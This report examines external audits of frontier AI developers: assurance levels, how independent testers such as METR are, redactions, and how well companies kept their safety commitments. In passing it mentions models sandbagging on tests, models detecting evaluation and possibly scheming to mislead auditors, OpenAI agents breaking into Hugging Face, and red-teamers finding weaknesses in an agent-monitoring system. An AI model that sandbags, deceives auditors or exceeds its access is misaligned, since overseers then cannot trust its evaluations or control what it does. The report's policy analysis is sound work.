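- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm once engineers connect it to software that carries out long chains of small tasks.
- The company protects its public product well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

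They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its decision-making together. Hardware matters because an auditor who knows how much computing power a company has can ask what the unexplained part was used for, which might reveal an undeclared model.

#### The four assurance levels

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on trust. The costs below are rough estimates, and the last column gives the group's expectations in January 2026.

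| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could rule out | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface, with filters on or off, plus a few private documents | Glaring errors and basic failures of safeguards in that system | Already, in early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results and ignored policies in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
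| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including model weights, training data and decisions as managers make them | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

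Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

The upper levels are hard because auditors have to show that something did not happen. They can read every document a company gives them and still not know what the company left out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To catch these acts, auditors would need constant monitoring and a reliable record of what the company's computers had been doing, and nobody had yet built tools that could do this at the scale of a frontier developer.

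Money is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled people, since even several million dollars a year is little for a company that trains frontier models. The group estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety tests.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer announces that "this model passed our weapons tests".

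At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks asking the model their own private questions about chemistry and biology. They also read some internal papers about that one system. If they find nothing, they can report that standard methods did not bring out a dangerous ability, but not that a more skilled tester would also have failed. They also can't confirm that the developer ran its own tests as described, because at this level they mostly take the developer's word.

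At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They also interview staff to learn whether the managers who approved the release followed the company's rules. A pass at this level means much more, but a company determined to cheat could still hide an untested model.

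AAL-3 auditors could draw some conclusions about the company's other models and about the year ahead, because they would monitor training and deployment as they happened and compare the company's declared projects with its use of computing power. They could establish that no major model had skipped the weapons tests, and they would know when an update had made an old result unreliable. They would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with their monitoring tools.

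At AAL-4, auditors would no longer make that assumption. Several independent teams would test the chips, inspect sites at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm the claim even to someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. A completely new method of evasion might still escape detection.

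Even an AAL-4 audit might not show how well the weapons tests predict a real attack. The levels mainly grade how far the auditors have to trust the company. Auditors should also judge the quality of the tests, but they are limited to the tests that exist. They might be certain that a model gave novices no useful help with a nerve agent and still not know how much it would help a trained chemist. More access also does not remove the statistical limits on what a clean result can show.

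A model that can detect when it is being tested could also mislead auditors, even if the company is honest. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from scheming well enough to undermine an audit, and a few months have now passed.

### Objections and replies

#### Access puts secrets at risk

Every auditor with access to a model's weights is one more person who could leak them or lose a password. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research stolen. Stolen weights could do far more harm than leaked financial accounts.

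Other industries manage similar risks. Companies preparing a merger, for example, let a small "clean team" study confidential files and keep its members out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on company premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. All 13 schemes that Raji and colleagues compared gave auditors some confidential access, so the researchers do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse it. They point out that companies can give access without handing over a copy of a model. For its face recognition tests, for example, NIST had companies run their models through a special interface.

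This reply is convincing for AAL-1, where auditors mostly use an ordinary interface, and fairly convincing for AAL-2. It is weaker at the higher levels, where auditors need white-box access, meaning they can fully inspect a model's weights and training data. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that keeps both the model and the test questions private, but only on small models that no customer uses. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs could in theory let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computing power to use at scale.

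#### An audit can make a weak standard look respectable

A company can pass an honest audit and use the result to distract people from a different problem. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software and advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The result did not address legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs of faces. Financial auditors call a related problem the "expectations gap". The public tends to think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

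Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. This would make a narrow audit easier to recognise but would not supply a good standard, and they concede that the field has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Even a detailed standard leaves room for judgement. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although a trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent.

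#### Auditors go soft on companies that pay them

The best evidence on this point comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors. Auditors needed certificates, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them, and an audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have.

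*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate agency made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the readings, and in the second year the researchers tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

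Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Duflo and colleagues could not tell which changes mattered most because they introduced them together.

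The experiment supports the objection, but it also shows that better rules can largely solve the problem. The problem may be harder to solve in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but two competent red teams may honestly disagree about the same model. There are also so few frontier developers that an auditing firm could easily come to depend on one for much of its income.

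Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditors, or having a central fund pay them. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers and an industry levy. They don't recommend a single model, but they want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They would forbid direct payment by the audited company only from AAL-3 upwards, so the conflict of interest would remain at the two lower levels, which they consider achievable soon.

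#### Testing produces information without consequences

The most serious objection is that if nobody has the power to act on a bad finding, an audit only makes the danger better known. Goodman largely concedes this by putting consequences at the end of the chain.

Publicity can still have some effect. Outside audits of algorithms have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products, as Raji and colleagues point out, and some companies have voluntarily suspended sales. Most of those audits dealt with harms that people could see and object to, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. A confidential finding about a weapons risk is much less likely to cause an outcry.

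Gujarat shows how much the consequences of an audit matter. Once the audits became more accurate, the plants cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include closing a plant, for the worst offenders. The regulator already had those powers but had mostly ignored the audits because it did not believe them, so reliable testing made an existing threat credible. For frontier AI, a voluntary promise to hire an auditor provides no such threat, however accurate the auditor is.

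Brundage and colleagues look to buyers and insurers for some of the pressure on developers. They want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and they think insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Neither measure would put much pressure on a developer that sells little to governments or businesses, and the group accepts that market pressure may not be enough without regulation.

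## How independent is the outside testing done today?

Outsiders can test a public model without the developer's permission, but they need it to examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records. The best-known testers, including METR and AISI, do not rely on fees from the companies they examine, but they do depend on those companies for access and often for permission to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

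### Who tests, and on what terms

The British government pays for AISI, and developers work with it voluntarily. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse, along with the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. Developers can't cut AISI's budget, but one that disliked its findings could decline the next test. The government also hopes for investment from these companies, which is partly why it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

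The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and also relies on voluntary agreements. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The government's August 2026 framework with developers is private, so outsiders can't tell which findings the government would publish.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. AISI is one of its funders, so two of the main testers are less separate than they may appear.

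METR's record gives little reason to suspect that it wants to find danger, though some of its other donors are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

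METR's terms change from one job to the next:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public would miss. METR did not think its methods at the time would have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it a month with their most capable internal models. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, as METR explains in a post reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.
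- In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it.
- In October 2026 it reviewed another part of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

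Even an unused veto can affect what a report says, because testers may soften a draft they expect the company to block. There is no sign that this happened in October, but readers could not tell if it had.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the model's release on 5 February. Apollo found that the model's output often included remarks about being tested, and decided that it could not learn enough to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card. A tester that depended more on Anthropic's goodwill might have given a reassuring assessment instead.

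Developers also hire specialists, and they usually choose the firm, define the task and decide whether the results appear in the system card. Bounty hunters have a different incentive because they are paid only when they find a flaw. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. It selected the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found, so anyone who succeeded could report the jailbreak to OpenAI but could not publish it.

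#### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Each ran its own tests and relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other. Few outsiders know as much as these two companies about how such models fail, and neither depended on the other for fees. But they tested only models that were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release. Each company also had reasons both to embarrass its competitor and to avoid starting a feud.

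Rivals can also withdraw access. A few weeks before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but this was at its own discretion.

| Tester | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access and time | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
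| AISI | The developer, by agreeing to a test | UK government | Often unreleased models; time agreed case by case | AISI, subject to confidentiality |
| CAISI | The developer, by agreeing to a test | US government | Up to 30 days before release under the 2026 order | The government, under a private framework |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI |
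| METR, four developers (February–March 2026) | The developers | As above | Internal models and raw reasoning; one month | Each developer, for its own non-public evidence |
| METR, research at Anthropic (August–October 2026) | Anthropic | As above | Internal data and staff interviews; 11 weeks | Anthropic, for non-public information |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Anthropic | Terms unpublished | Two early versions; under two weeks before release | Terms unpublished |
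| Hired specialists | The developer | The developer | Set by contract | Usually the developer |
| Bounty hunters, OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI, from among applicants | OpenAI, for success only | The product with its safeguards on | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI cross-tests (2025) | Each other | Each paid for its own tests | Released models with some safeguards relaxed; several weeks | Each published its own results |
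| Uninvited researchers | Themselves | Universities, employers or themselves | The public product, unless the developer bans them | Nobody, but the developer may threaten to sue |

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The deepest outside examination of a frontier developer so far may be METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR called the access unprecedented. It also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential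 RSI in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers and desks and could use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the team's risk analyses, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

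#### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

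METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The result seems to have surprised METR's staff. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

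#### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

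That reason is plausible, because anyone worried about a race between AI companies should hesitate to publish advice that could speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

METR could state its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and say whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, because readers at least know where the gaps are.

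The public still has to rely on METR's judgement, more than METR thinks ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so a second qualified team might have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would give the evidence to a body with power over the company.

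#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

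Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". This criticism seems fair. The public wording was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but Anthropic's policy called for new measures at a doubling, and few readers would have guessed how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

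METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but the official review called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the timing, although Anthropic had already told investors to expect the announcement.

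#### How far METR's independence went

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR as an "independent monitoring group". The description best fits METR's funding, since METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used free tokens.

METR was less independent in its control over the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a known bad result. But the public has good reason to care about that division, and the company under examination was able to remove the check.

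One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic but declined the offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such cases will probably be common because so few people are qualified for either job.

METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Donations cannot remove that pressure, because even an evaluator with $71 million can test only what the public can unless a company gives it more access.

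Developers have reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers also depend on a developer's staff, who know which records exist and which questions are worth asking. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the possibility of employees losing their jobs over how they dealt with a tester.

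After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not identify the information or the organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust", as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports. OpenAI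 denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

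The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot settle the matter while OpenAI keeps the alleged breach secret. Only Korbak's account clearly ties his dismissal to METR, so the three cases may differ.

OpenAI has not publicly cut METR off. On 22 October, METR published a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to silence METR. However, the exercise covered the system as it stood up to 21 July, and a company can allow outside testing while discouraging its staff from speaking frankly with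 the testers.

The three researchers warned that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably tell the next evaluator less. Developers could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share with evaluators and showing evaluators those rules.

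### Testers nobody invited

Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Many of these testers have no agreement with the developer, so they can publish without approval but have the least protection.

A red team has to get around a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. Researchers who do this can lose their accounts, and those in the United States may also fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under copyright rules against breaking digital locks. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also gives little guidance on research that looks for racial bias rather than security flaws.

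*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules on disclosing flaws. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers for their work (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

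A researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request, and a company that waited to learn who was who might let someone collect instructions for a weapon. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could run a fair appeals process for suspended accounts. Outside vetting would also address their concern that developers tend to favour researchers they like when granting special access. Some companies had promised not to sue security researchers but had kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, which made the promise much less useful to a critic.

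In 2025 Longpre and a larger group turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, but a finder has no standard way to warn all of them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they proposed three changes:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for the researchers who use it;
- disclosure programmes at every developer, covering a wide range of flaws and backed by a safe harbour;
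- a shared system that passes a report to every company it may affect.

Software companies have had similar arrangements for decades. AI flaws are harder to fit into them because a model may fail only some of the time, and people may disagree about whether a biased answer counts as a flaw.

Companies now offer outside researchers some protection. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for jailbreaks as well as ordinary software bugs, and in January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. These changes help most with research the company has already decided to welcome. Researchers who study a subject outside a bounty's scope, or publish before the company has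 fixed the flaw, still take a risk.

### The auditors of the White House Accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their external auditors. Anthropic has named some likely candidates. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the company's pledge under the accord, then lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and Hugging Face among several others in early discussions. Not all of them will necessarily serve as auditors in the accord's sense. METR has explained in the past that it did not claim to have audited anyone.

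Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture therefore gains when customers trust Claude. Its evaluators may be honest, but a financial auditor with a comparable stake in a client's products would struggle to qualify as independent.

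US law has safeguards for the auditors of listed companies, most of which Congress added or strengthened after the Enron accounting scandal. The accord, as reported, partly includes one of the eight safeguards listed below and lacks the other seven.

| Safeguard for financial audits of US listed companies | White House Accord |
|---|---|
| Independent directors hire the auditor and oversee its work | Partly: an independent board committee reviews the auditor's reports, but the company does the hiring |
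| The auditor applies accounting rules that the company did not write | No: companies set their own minimum standards, though they have agreed to work on shared ones |
| The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting | No rule reported |
| The lead auditor must step aside after five years | No rule reported |
| Audit staff must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client | No rule reported |
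| The auditor's opinion is public | No: reports go to the board committee |
| The company must disclose that it has changed auditors, and any disagreement with the old one | No rule reported |
| A public oversight board inspects auditors and can bar them | No such body |

The missing rule on changing auditors may be one of the easiest to add. Without it, a company that receives a harsh report can quietly hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. To enforce these rules, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

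Evaluators have also begun writing their own rules. METR (2025) noted in a progress report that one standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A developer could write AEF-1 into its accord auditor's contract without waiting for a new public body.

Even an auditor with all these protections would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can count cash, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on it. If the auditors hired this winter can see only what the company shows them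 and report only to its board, the public will have no way to judge how they dealt with these measurement problems.

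## Have developers kept their commitments?

The White House Accord is too new to judge, because its first deadline falls on 31 December 2026. Large developers have mostly kept their 2023 and 2024 promises to publish a document or join a body. They have shown much less evidence of keeping the harder ones from those years, such as testing for every danger on the White House's list, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept its word.

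### The White House promises, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each. Three of the indicators concern red-teaming: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the risks the White House listed.

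The researchers gave a company a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company could influence its score through what it published. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. If both researchers had answered by coin flip, they would have agreed on about half the items, so this rate is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

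The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. A little of this gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership largely decided who got one of the 30 points. These six companies also build many of the most advanced models, so they may have had more safety work to report even without the commitments.

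| Indicator | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for developing safety standards | 16 |
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Shares non-public safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Uses outside red-teamers | 8 |
| Red-teams its models internally | 7 |
| Reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Shares non-public safety information with governments | 2 |
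| Red-teams for all the promised risks | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect disloyal staff | 1 |

The companies did best on commitments that were easy to meet or good for business. All 16 got the point for a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). All 16 also described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government direct access to their models, and only those two showed evidence of red-teaming across all the promised risks. Six signatories, including Adobe and IBM, showed no evidence of red-teaming.

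Companies also scored poorly on the promise to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, with an average of 34% and eight companies on zero. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet, but outsiders have to know about a bounty to respond to it, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the zeros.

Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no models for sound or images, so they met the commitment without doing anything. Leaving watermarking out would lower the overall average to about 47%.

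#### Two figures for the security of model weights

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, from a table that lists Palantir at 100%, but in the text Wang and colleagues count Palantir among eleven companies with zero and state that no company got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7%, and Amazon and Google scored 33.3%, so the average is (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) ÷ 16, or about 17%. The correction also slightly lowers the overall average, which Wang and colleagues gave as 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025.

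The 17% score may reflect how little companies disclose more than how weak their security is, since describing defences in detail could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have published more without much danger.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no proof, so the company may still have done the work. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish evidence that they had kept their other promises. Some zeros may also concern models that the promises did not cover. For example, the September 2023 signatories had promised to red-team only models more powerful than their own best.

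A company could also earn a point without doing the work well. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but the study counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted a bug bounty toward its commitments without specifying that it covered AI.

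Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check after the first year, gives several examples of weak compliance. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta offered bounties that excluded jailbreaks or help with misuse. He thought these programmes technically met the promise because its wording was so vague. He was harsher on OpenAI, whose bounty excluded problems with its models altogether. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for outside reporting when they scored documents from up to five months later, so either the company had improved its programme or they were more lenient than Stein-Perlman.

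Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, an ability on the White House's list. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did test how well its models could hack on their own, which might be a step towards self-copying. This is only a partial answer, because a hacking test does not measure whether a model can copy itself.

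A yes-or-no score does not measure how thorough the testing was, as the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one insider told the newspaper, adding that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The company still scored 100% for red-teaming because the commitment set no minimum time or effort.

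The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI had used outside red-teamers on GPT-4 before it signed in July 2023, so it would have earned at least one of its points anyway. Measuring the effect would require scores from before the promises, or from similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether the promise changed their plans. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises, although the page contains only the company's own account.

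### Who has published a Seoul framework

The central Seoul promise is easier to check because it required each signatory to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024. The total rose to twenty when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, three days before the frameworks were due, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

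| Status in METR's lists | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related, but not a framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already included the same twelve in March 2025, though xAI's framework was still a draft. The deadline seems to have prompted most of the companies that were going to publish at all, since none of the other eight published one during the rest of that year.

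METR's December count appears to be the latest to cover every signatory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published frameworks by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Some of the missing companies could argue that they build nothing near the frontier. Samsung's document, for instance, is about AI that runs on its devices. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which sell general-purpose models in competition with the American developers.

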